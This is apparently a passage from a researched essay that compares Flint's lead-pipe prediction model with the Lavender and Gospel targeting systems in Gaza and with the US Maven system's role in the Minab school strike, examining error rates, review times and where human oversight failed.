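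The cause was a change in where the crews dug, and dropping the model was only part of that change. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward, and later wanted crews to check every house on the blocks they visited. A contractor who followed those instructions would have had a low success rate even with the model's scores. The handover was also poor. AECOM's project manager said the firm had received only a "heat map" of the city, whereas Schwartz said his team had offered a score for every address and that his five emails went unanswered. Officials never looked at the scores, so they can hardly have rejected them, and algorithm aversion explains only part of what happened.

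### Fairness and the cost of digging everywhere

The city had good reasons to want every home checked. Residents complained when crews dug up a neighbour's pipe and left theirs alone, and AECOM's manager thought people would not trust a computer prediction that their water was safe. Such doubts were reasonable, since about 50 of every 1,000 homes with a predicted 5 per cent chance of lead would have it. Abernethy told Georgia Tech about meeting a resident who "may not have her pipes replaced because of some line in my code". Hydrovac inspections had also missed some lead, which is why Weaver switched to full excavation in mid-2018.

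But the city could have checked every home starting with the highest scores, so that the homes most likely to have lead got new pipes first. Instead, it dug so much in low-risk areas that thousands of families waited longer with lead pipes, while many others learned that their pipes were safe. AECOM had planned to replace 6,000 lines a year.

The decision also cost money. Webb and colleagues assume $5,000 for each replacement and $3,000 for each unnecessary excavation. If r is the share of digs that find a hazardous line, the cost per replaced line is

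5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1).

At 70 per cent this is about $6,300, and at 15 per cent it is $22,000. The actual difference in 2018 was smaller because AECOM used cheap hydrovac inspections for part of the year.

Legal action obliged Flint to use the model again in 2019. Under a 2017 settlement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the American Civil Liberties Union, the city had to replace lines at 18,000 homes by 2019. The environmental group argued that Flint was removing lead more slowly than the settlement required, and the state threatened to stop reimbursing the work. Weaver still intended to check every line. The researchers' company, BlueConduit, now offers similar predictions to other cities. The United States had about six million lead service lines when Route Fifty published its article.

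### Learning from mistakes

PG&E had 42 hours between its first preparations and the July shutoff order, while Flint could have changed its plan after any week of digging. Most of the direct harm from a mistaken shutoff ends when the power returns, and a crew can refill an unnecessary hole. Nobody can undo the harm from a catastrophic fire or from lead a child has already drunk. In both cases, missing a real danger is therefore worse than acting on a false alarm, though an outage can kill someone who relies on medical equipment.

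The utilities differ most in what they can learn after a decision. A dig in Flint showed what the pipe was made of, so critics needed only a year of records to show that the crews were digging in the wrong places. When PG&E turns off a line, it can't find out whether the score was right. If an officer overruled a good score and left the power on, the mistake would usually go unnoticed, because most dangerous winds don't start a fire.

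Unlike Flint, which could inspect homes at random to test its model, PG&E can't leave dangerous lines on at random. It can instead study the lines that stay on because their risk scores fall just below the shutoff threshold. If those lines cause far fewer outages and fires than predicted, the model probably also overestimates the risk just above the threshold, and PG&E may be cutting off customers unnecessarily.

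## Lavender: scoring people as suspected militants in Gaza

Lavender is software that reportedly scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Outsiders can check Flint's choices against the city's digging records, but nobody outside the Israeli military has such records for Lavender. What the public knows about it comes from anonymous intelligence officers, a lecture and a book by senior commanders, and the military's own statements. The officers and the military both say people approved targets, but they disagree about how much those people checked.

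### Scores for people, suggestions for buildings

Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the Lavender program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

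For a December 2024 article, The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's AI, and three of them independently described such a score. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Changes of address or phone number are much less useful as a sign in a war, when families flee and lend or lose their phones.

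The training data may also have caused errors. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model that learns from their phone habits will tend to flag other civilians who communicate in the same way.

Officers could change the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when they were short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. The list reached 37,000 people at its peak, and when the threshold was low, it began to fill with police officers and civil defence staff. The figure of 37,000 therefore depends on where the threshold was set and is a poor measure of how many militants there were.

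The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is a separate system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to the Post, its algorithms could pick out small changes in years of satellite images, such as signs of a buried rocket launcher, and cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. The figures of 37,000 people and a 10 per cent error rate are for Lavender, not the Gospel.

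### From a high score to a strike

In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, the military bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever his rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so officers did not know who they were. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without a full check of each name. For a suspected junior militant, they described these steps:

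1. Lavender gives the person a score above the current threshold.
2. An officer checks that the person is a man, for example by listening to his voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on this.
3. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerts an officer when the man enters his family's house.
4. Officers compare the number of civilians they expect to kill with a fixed limit. Two sources put the limit at 15 and 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks, and B. said it changed over time.
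5. The air force bombs the house, usually with an unguided bomb.

The second step could catch a person flagged by mistake only if that person was a woman, since Hamas has no women in its armed wing. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. B. also said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

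Junior staff also made some important choices. One source said that when the pace of strikes dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), a statement they updated in October 2026, they describe Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Under their rules, being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians from that attack before deciding whether to strike.

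*Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the military's earlier reply to the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database". A database can store scores, so this reply does not rule out that Lavender holds them. Space War also pointed out that Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members would in effect be a list of potential targets. Fortune (2024) reported the military's stronger denial that it uses AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

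That denial is hard to accept. Besides the Post's three sources, the head of a military data science centre told an audience at Tel Aviv University in 2023 about a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He was describing a system the military had used in 2021, and he did not call it Lavender in the remarks Abraham quotes. But his description matches Lavender, and he was an officer with no reason to damage the military.

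The larger disagreement is about what happened after the score.

| Question | Abraham's sources | IDF | The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | A score from 1 to 100 | Links between existing intelligence records | A percentage score |
| How do officers check a person's identity as a militant? | For junior suspects, only that he is a man | An analyst's independent examination and an intelligence officer's approval | Usually human-derived intelligence; at times only that he is a man, or nothing |
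| How long does this take? | About 20 seconds | No figure | Three minutes to five hours |
| How do officers weigh civilian deaths? | Against a fixed limit | Separately for each strike | Often with software that estimates how many people are present |

The IDF statement mainly describes procedures, and the other two columns describe what officers remember doing. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the procedures or if commanders relaxed them. In US cargo screening, auditors found such departures from policy only by checking individual files. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) quotes Israeli experts who place both systems at the "very preliminary stages" of creating a target. Even if they are right, an early stage can decide the outcome when later stages add little.

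### The disputed 20 seconds

The Post's account supports parts of both versions. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation, so not all reviews took seconds. But two people told the newspaper that when the war began, the military cut the human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male, the same check B. described.

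In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), three American researchers call the early reports of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Their only source for this is the Post's article, which doesn't support such a firm conclusion. It shows that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but it also contains separate testimony that some reviews were as cursory as B. said. Very short checks most likely happened in some units during some weeks, but nobody has published enough to say how many targets passed through them.

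Their point about commanders is stronger, and Abraham's sources support it. Commanders set the threshold, approved the system after a test showed 90 per cent accuracy, and reduced the corroboration they required. Someone who has accepted that one name in ten will be wrong has little reason to require long reviews, so accepting that error rate and hurrying the checks were parts of the same policy. One source said that officers treated mistakes "statistically".

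This also means automation bias is only a partial explanation. B. knew the machine made errors but followed an instruction to rely on it. He defended it, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Training officers like him to be more sceptical would have changed little unless their orders gave them time to check and permission to refuse.

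### What a longer review would have cost

The review times make a large difference at this scale. The table uses the peak list of 37,000 names. The last column assumes that about 300 people each reviewed cases for eight hours a day. The staff number is the Post's figure for the military's target centre early in the war.

| Time per case | Total work | Time for 300 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
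| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 77 days |

The number of names alone doesn't explain why each check was so short. The centre's staff had other work, including handling the Gospel's suggestions, but even if only a third of them had reviewed Lavender's list, they could have spent half an hour on each name and finished in about 23 days. That would have been a serious delay for an army that wanted to strike at once, but it was possible. B. said he handled dozens of names a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. He may have spent the rest of his day tracking people or estimating civilian deaths.

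If one flag in ten was wrong, 3,700 people were flagged in error. If a 30-minute review would have caught half of these errors, the military would have needed about 18,300 extra hours to remove 1,850 people from the list, or about ten analyst hours each. That count excludes the families who would have been at home with them. An intelligence officer who defended the policy told Abraham that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". When ten hours of review could save a life, that defence is weak for strikes on junior militants, whom one of his colleagues called "garbage targets".

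Extra time helps only if the reviewer has new evidence to examine. If a militant has passed his phone to his brother, the phone will look just as suspicious after half an hour with the same records. To catch that mistake, the reviewer needs a recent photograph, a recognised voice or a human source. The Post reported that the military matched live photographs of people in their homes with pictures in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that a match proved only a man's identity, not that he was still an active militant.

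An analyst could open a recommendation and see the data behind it, but the daily reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. The commanders therefore had the authority to reject a target but lacked the information they needed to know when to doubt one.

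### Ten per cent of what?

The reported error rate comes from a test done before Lavender was used more widely. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had flagged, and found that it had classified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The error rate of about 10 per cent is therefore the share of flagged people whom Lavender misclassified. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly flagged.

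Without that detail, "10 per cent error" is ambiguous. It could mean that Lavender missed 10 per cent of real militants, in which case we would still not know how many civilians it flagged. The figure cannot be the share of all non-militants in Gaza who were wrongly flagged, because that would amount to well over 200,000 people, as the base-rate example shows, and the list was never that long.

Even with the right denominator, the 10 per cent error rate is uncertain. Sampling error is the smallest problem, since a rate of 10 per cent observed in a sample of 300 is compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 14 per cent. A larger problem is that it is unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham first describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", then writes that the other 10 per cent did not belong to its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government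 would meet the first criterion but not the second. If the checkers counted such people as correct identifications, the share of flagged people who were not fighters was above 10 per cent.

Lowering the threshold can also make an earlier accuracy test out of date. Suppose the tested sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 90 per cent of them militants. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 names, only 60 per cent of whom are militants. The full list of 37,000 now contains 8,800 errors, or 24 per cent, but the test result on file is still 90 per cent. In practice, officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets. They would have needed a new test each time, and Abraham's sources mention only one.

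A strike on a correctly identified militant can still go wrong, because the militant may be out when the bomb falls or the count of civilians inside may be wrong. The Post's soldier described a program that estimated how full buildings were by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and dividing by the number of people thought to live in the area. It showed a green light if the result was 25 per cent or less. The program did not count children without phones or anyone whose phone battery was flat. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

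### What nobody outside can verify

Later evidence has added testimony but no records. The documentary *NAZA*, whose title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, appeared at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years and had already published some of the testimony in their investigative reports. The film therefore does not independently confirm those reports. The Post did its own interviews, but nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, so nobody can rule out that some spoke to both the Post and the directors.

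The IDF replied the next day that nobody could verify whether the film's witnesses had served in the military. In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, it denied having let AI select targets or having approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, Ben Kimon reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). By then it was also objecting that the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify, according to Shapiro's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (2026). That objection is reasonable when applied to an intelligence officer's views on national strategy, but it has less force against B.'s description of his own 20-second check.

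Gaza's health authorities say more than 73,000 Palestinians have been killed, Balmer reported in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026). No public record shows how many of them died in strikes that began with a Lavender score, how often reviewers rejected a name, or what the threshold was on any day. The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak conclude in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. A court would need the facts missing from the public record to reach the same conclusion about particular strikes. The military could supply most of them from its logs, if it kept the scores, the times officers opened each file and the results of each attack.

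### More targets and less restraint

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that software that identifies targets can lead to more destruction whatever its error rate. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the laws of war forbid some attacks but never require an army to strike a lawful target. Armies have usually struck far fewer targets than the law allowed, some because they held back for moral or practical reasons and others because they could not find every target. If software can identify 50 lawful targets a day where people could identify 100 a year, the difficulty of finding targets no longer limits an army. An army that hates its enemy may then destroy far more than before without breaking the laws of war. Shereshevsky considers this a deeper danger than automation bias, which he found no evidence of in his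 own experiment on strike decisions.

A small calculation supports the view that accuracy is separate from restraint. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. If ten strikes on such houses kill everyone inside, and one of the ten targets is a misidentified civilian, 9 militants and 101 civilians die. Perfect identification would prevent the mistaken strike, but 90 civilians would still die. Eliminating all of Lavender's errors would therefore reduce civilian deaths in this example by about 11 per cent. The remaining deaths result from the decision to bomb junior militants at home and to accept ten civilian deaths for each.

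The destruction might have been as great without the software, and Shereshevsky treats this as an open question. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he answered, "I don't care about targets," and demanded that the army bring down buildings. This account suggests that the government might have bombed whole districts even without a target list.

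Ben Daniel draws the opposite lesson, that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army could approve. The strike figures partly support him. The army struck about 750 targets a day in those first two days, from a list it had compiled over years. It reported 15,000 targets after 35 days, an average of about 430 a day and roughly triple the rate of the 2014 war. The air force could evidently bomb quickly before Lavender's wider use began, but it would have run out of approved targets. Two people told the Post that the Gospel refilled the list and let the campaign continue without a pause.

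The case for the software's influence is strongest for attacks on individuals in their family homes. Officers working by hand had handled a few dozen senior commanders, but they could not have identified thousands of junior militants and known when each was at home. Without Lavender and the tracking programs, the military might have destroyed as many buildings, but it could hardly have targeted so many individuals at home.

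Shany and Shereshevsky suggest changing the rule on proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The new rule could presume that strikes relying on decision-support software are illegal above a fixed number of civilian deaths, or allow them only against important targets. B.'s testimony suggests that a numerical limit would constrain attacks. He said that when commanders lowered the permitted number of civilian deaths from 15 to five, attacks became "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was home. Lavender was still producing names, and commanders later raised the limit again. Shereshevsky concedes that a fixed limit could tempt an armed group to keep its fighters among even more civilians, and that states would have to agree on which targets are important.

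## The Maven Smart System and the school strike in Minab

The Maven Smart System, the main targeting software of the US armed forces, deals mostly with places and equipment, whereas Lavender reportedly scored people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. American target records still listed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a paramilitary force. The commanders who approved the strike had full authority to refuse it, and according to later reports, they had bypassed warnings that such records were out of date.

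### From sensor to strike order

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts that Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and that the software company Palantir stepped in. Two articles describe the present system: Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, written for the news site Semafor. Together they suggest roughly this sequence:

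1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data.
2. Detection software picks out objects such as vehicles, and Maven combines the feeds into one shared picture of the battlefield.
3. Staff add fixed sites from target records, which intelligence agencies keep for years before a war.
4. A language model, a program that reads and writes text, summarises relevant documents and helps to sort possible targets by type and importance.
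5. Maven proposes which unit should attack, from what direction and with what weapon.
6. An officer selects the target and the plan by clicking on a screen.
7. After the strike, Maven reviews damage reports and produces a new list.

The officer still makes the choice, which puts Maven at level 3 or 4 on the scale of automation. But with a single approval, the officer accepts that the site's recorded identity is correct, that destroying the site is worth the risk to civilians, and that the plan will work. Much of Maven's calculation concerns the plan. The identity of a fixed site may rest on a label that an analyst wrote years earlier, and calculating routes and choosing weapons does not check whether that label is still correct.

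Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven had replaced eight or nine systems with a single tool. This saves time, but it may also make it harder to notice when two sources disagree. A single score combining satellite and radar data would have made it harder for Petrov to notice that the two disagreed.

Correctly detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside it. Shabibi writes that during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

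In an older comparison, Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. That comparison tested an earlier version, so it does not show how accurate the software used in 2026 was. Better recognition of vehicles would not have saved the school, since nobody doubted that a building stood at those coordinates.

### A target every four minutes

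US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to the White House, or about one every four minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign. He said in March that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster.

Reports differ on how much the software did to choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target if officers accept it, but neither shows that Claude suggested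 the school.

Maven was probably not needed to find the target, because the school building was already on an American target list, according to The Washington Post (2026). Albergotti's sources thought the naval base had probably come from a list Centcom had compiled over decades. They called the base a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance, and said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Maven may still have ranked the base or matched a missile to it. Old records are also hard to separate from new software, because intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven itself, according to a former senior defence official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

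Maven has spread further since the war began. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Anthropic no longer supplies the language model. Klare reported in May that the government had barred the company from military work for refusing to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others instead.

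Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern is reasonable for a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but less convincing for the campaign as a whole. At an average of 342 targets a day, checking each for half an hour would take 171 hours, which is a day's work for about 21 people. Even 1,000 targets on the first day would have needed only 63 people for one eight-hour shift, and most fixed sites could have been checked weeks earlier. Careful checking was therefore feasible, although it would not answer Shereshevsky's separate argument that software which finds more targets leads to more destruction.

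### A school inside an old record

The school building in Minab was once part of the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence was built between the school and the base, the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Satellite images analysed by Human Rights Watch show the lines of a football pitch in the courtyard by August 2017 (TIME, 2026). The school also had a website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

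At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* supports the main point, citing a US official who said that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike and that the people who developed targets did not know. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, who could be the same people.

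The table lists these reports alongside CNN's findings on the last months before the war. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relays those findings in detail in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026).

| When | What the evidence showed | What happened to the target record |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and base in one compound | Military label |
| 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance | No change |
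| August 2017 | A football pitch in the yard | No change |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site has changed | The note stays in a separate tool |
| December 2025 | People apparently playing in the yard | No change |
| Before the attack | Two databases warn that Iranian records need updating | Commanders reportedly bypass the warnings |
| 28 February 2026 | A school day, with parents arriving to collect children | The strike goes ahead |

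The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, two years after the pitch became visible, so its age alone does not explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the images, or those who did saw what the label had led them to expect. Newer images would have helped only if someone had examined them and been willing to doubt the label.

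On the morning of the strike, the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, and teachers called parents to pick up their children. The missiles arrived between about 10:00 and 10:45. Just Security counts three, while the Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school.

The death toll is also uncertain. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and estimates the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, figures that CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* repeated in March. That count is probably too high, because Airwars spent months checking names and arrived at a lower one.

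### The warning that commanders bypassed

*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that three unnamed sources told CNN in July that senior commanders had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts were part of the software that staff use to develop targets. The warnings came from both the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and MARS, the automated system that is years late in replacing it.

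CNN's sources described pressure from Pentagon leaders to produce targets quickly in the last days before the war and in the weeks after it began. Analysts did not have time to update every record, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that could most directly threaten American forces. They left lower-priority records unchanged, some with information ten years old, and commanders approved those targets too. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

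Updating the information on mobile targets first made sense. A launcher moves within hours, so an old position is useless, and missing the launcher could lead to American deaths. The mistake was to strike the other sites without updating the information on them too. A fixed building would still have been there the next day, and the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, so leaving one for later would have made little difference.

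If bombing a school is 1,000 times as bad as leaving one building of a naval base standing for another day, the action threshold is 1,000 / 1,001. Commanders should then strike only if they are more than 99.9 per cent sure that the building is military. If one military building in 500 passes to civilian use each year, about 2 per cent of labels are wrong after ten years. Labels that old are therefore right only about 98 per cent of the time, which is well below the threshold.

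The warnings reportedly applied to a large number of Iranian records, so they did not distinguish the school from hundreds of real military sites. A commander in a hurry could treat such a warning as routine, much as operators come to ignore an alarm that sounds constantly. US Customs automatically holds high-risk cargo, but a warning did not stop a target from going forward, so a stale record could evidently reach the strike list unless somebody intervened.

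More specific alerts were possible. Albergotti describes computer vision that looks for changes at a site by comparing images over time, although his sources did not know whether anyone had requested such a check in Minab. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps. If 20 of 1,000 records were wrong, and a program caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest, analysts would have 67 sites to examine, of which 18 would be real errors. At half an hour each, this would take about 34 hours. This is a good use of AI, but it would not have saved anyone if commanders had bypassed these alerts too.

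### Rival explanations

The first public explanations pointed to human error. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti wrote that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI would probably not have made such a mistake. Later reports focused on the databases, the commanders and finally the use of AI.

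| Explanation | Main report | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Human error in reading and updating intelligence | Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
| Databases without links between them | Bloomberg, June, relayed by The Decoder | Accounts of the investigation; a named retired general criticised the neglect of targeting |
| Bypassed warnings | CNN, July | Three unnamed sources |
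| Cuts to civilian-protection staff | Associated Press, summer | One unnamed former official and one named former employee |
| Flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI | Bloomberg, October, relayed by Crust News | Accounts of an unpublished Pentagon report |

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different stages. An analyst's failure to update the record explains why the label was wrong, and the missing link between databases explains why the 2019 note did not correct it. If CNN's sources are right, commanders then gave up the last good chance to discover the error by bypassing warnings. The evidence is strongest for the wrong label, which fits the satellite images and the preliminary findings that several outlets reported. It is weaker for the bypassed warnings, since no document or named witness has confirmed that part of the account.

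Staff cuts probably made the error harder to catch, although the school had been mislabelled years before them. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported a 90 per cent cut to the Pentagon teams that help draw up no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence since 2024, told Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating the lists. But he also said that staff already knew the lists were out of date when he was there.

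"Overreliance on AI" is the hardest explanation to judge. Crust News, which is sharply critical of the administration, attributes the phrase to Bloomberg's account of the finished report and does not describe what the staff relied on AI to do. They may have trusted Maven's ranking of targets, or assumed that software had already checked the imagery. The finding need not contradict what officials said in March, because software can pass on a mistake that a human made. Just Security warned early on that Maven could make an old label look like the result of careful analysis.

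Even if staff did rely too much on Maven's output, commanders also gave too little weight to the databases' warnings, which were correct. People with the authority to act on those warnings chose not to, and calling the whole case automation bias would hide that choice. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) blames the Pentagon's way of choosing targets. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The same experts found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is a correlation, but it counts against the idea that checking targets must make an army less effective.

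Albergotti's contrast between humans and AI is too simple for the same reason. He writes that an internet search might have found the school, but the important question is why the process allowed a strike without such a search. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. Nobody has publicly established whether Centcom used it for Minab.

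### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October 2026. According to Cohen, a general from outside Centcom gave the command a version of it in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Crust News, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 16 October that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections of 3 November. By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility for a 2021 US strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul less than a month after it happened.

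WOKV's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* describes a defence bill that would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon releases its report. In July, Democratic senators demanded the full, unredacted investigation in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026).

After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, Cohen's sources said, but by early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab. They also said that Centcom had restricted access to interviews with the service members involved, which might have helped other commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the agency's review and that the two could not run at the same time. Even if that was a good reason to wait, the lessons stayed with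 a handful of officers while strikes on Iran continued.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible. Just Security, working from the preliminary findings, thought a war-crime prosecution unlikely because it would require proof of intent, and nobody involved appeared to know that the building was a school. It considered a case for dereliction of duty more realistic, since that requires only that a service member neglected a known duty. The warnings CNN later reported, that many records were old, do not show that anyone knew this building was a school, but they could strengthen a case for dereliction.

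The most useful evidence would be a record of what each person saw before approving the target, including the date of the label, the age of the image and any alert on the screen. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell whether the final approver ignored a visible warning, which would be a failure of judgement, or never saw the warning because someone else had already cleared it. In the second case, the approver would have had the authority to refuse the target but would not have seen the evidence for doing so.

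### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

In a November 2026 analysis for Airwars, Shabibi tested the claim by supporters of military AI that it can reduce such mistakes, comparing civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. Its developers had trained early models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. American forces had by then been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, which made the comparison possible. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and he found no evidence that it had made targeting more accurate. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

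The result counts against an obvious improvement from Maven, but it does not show that Maven caused the extra harm. The later period includes strikes that did not use Maven, and the number that did is secret. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described the country at that time as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

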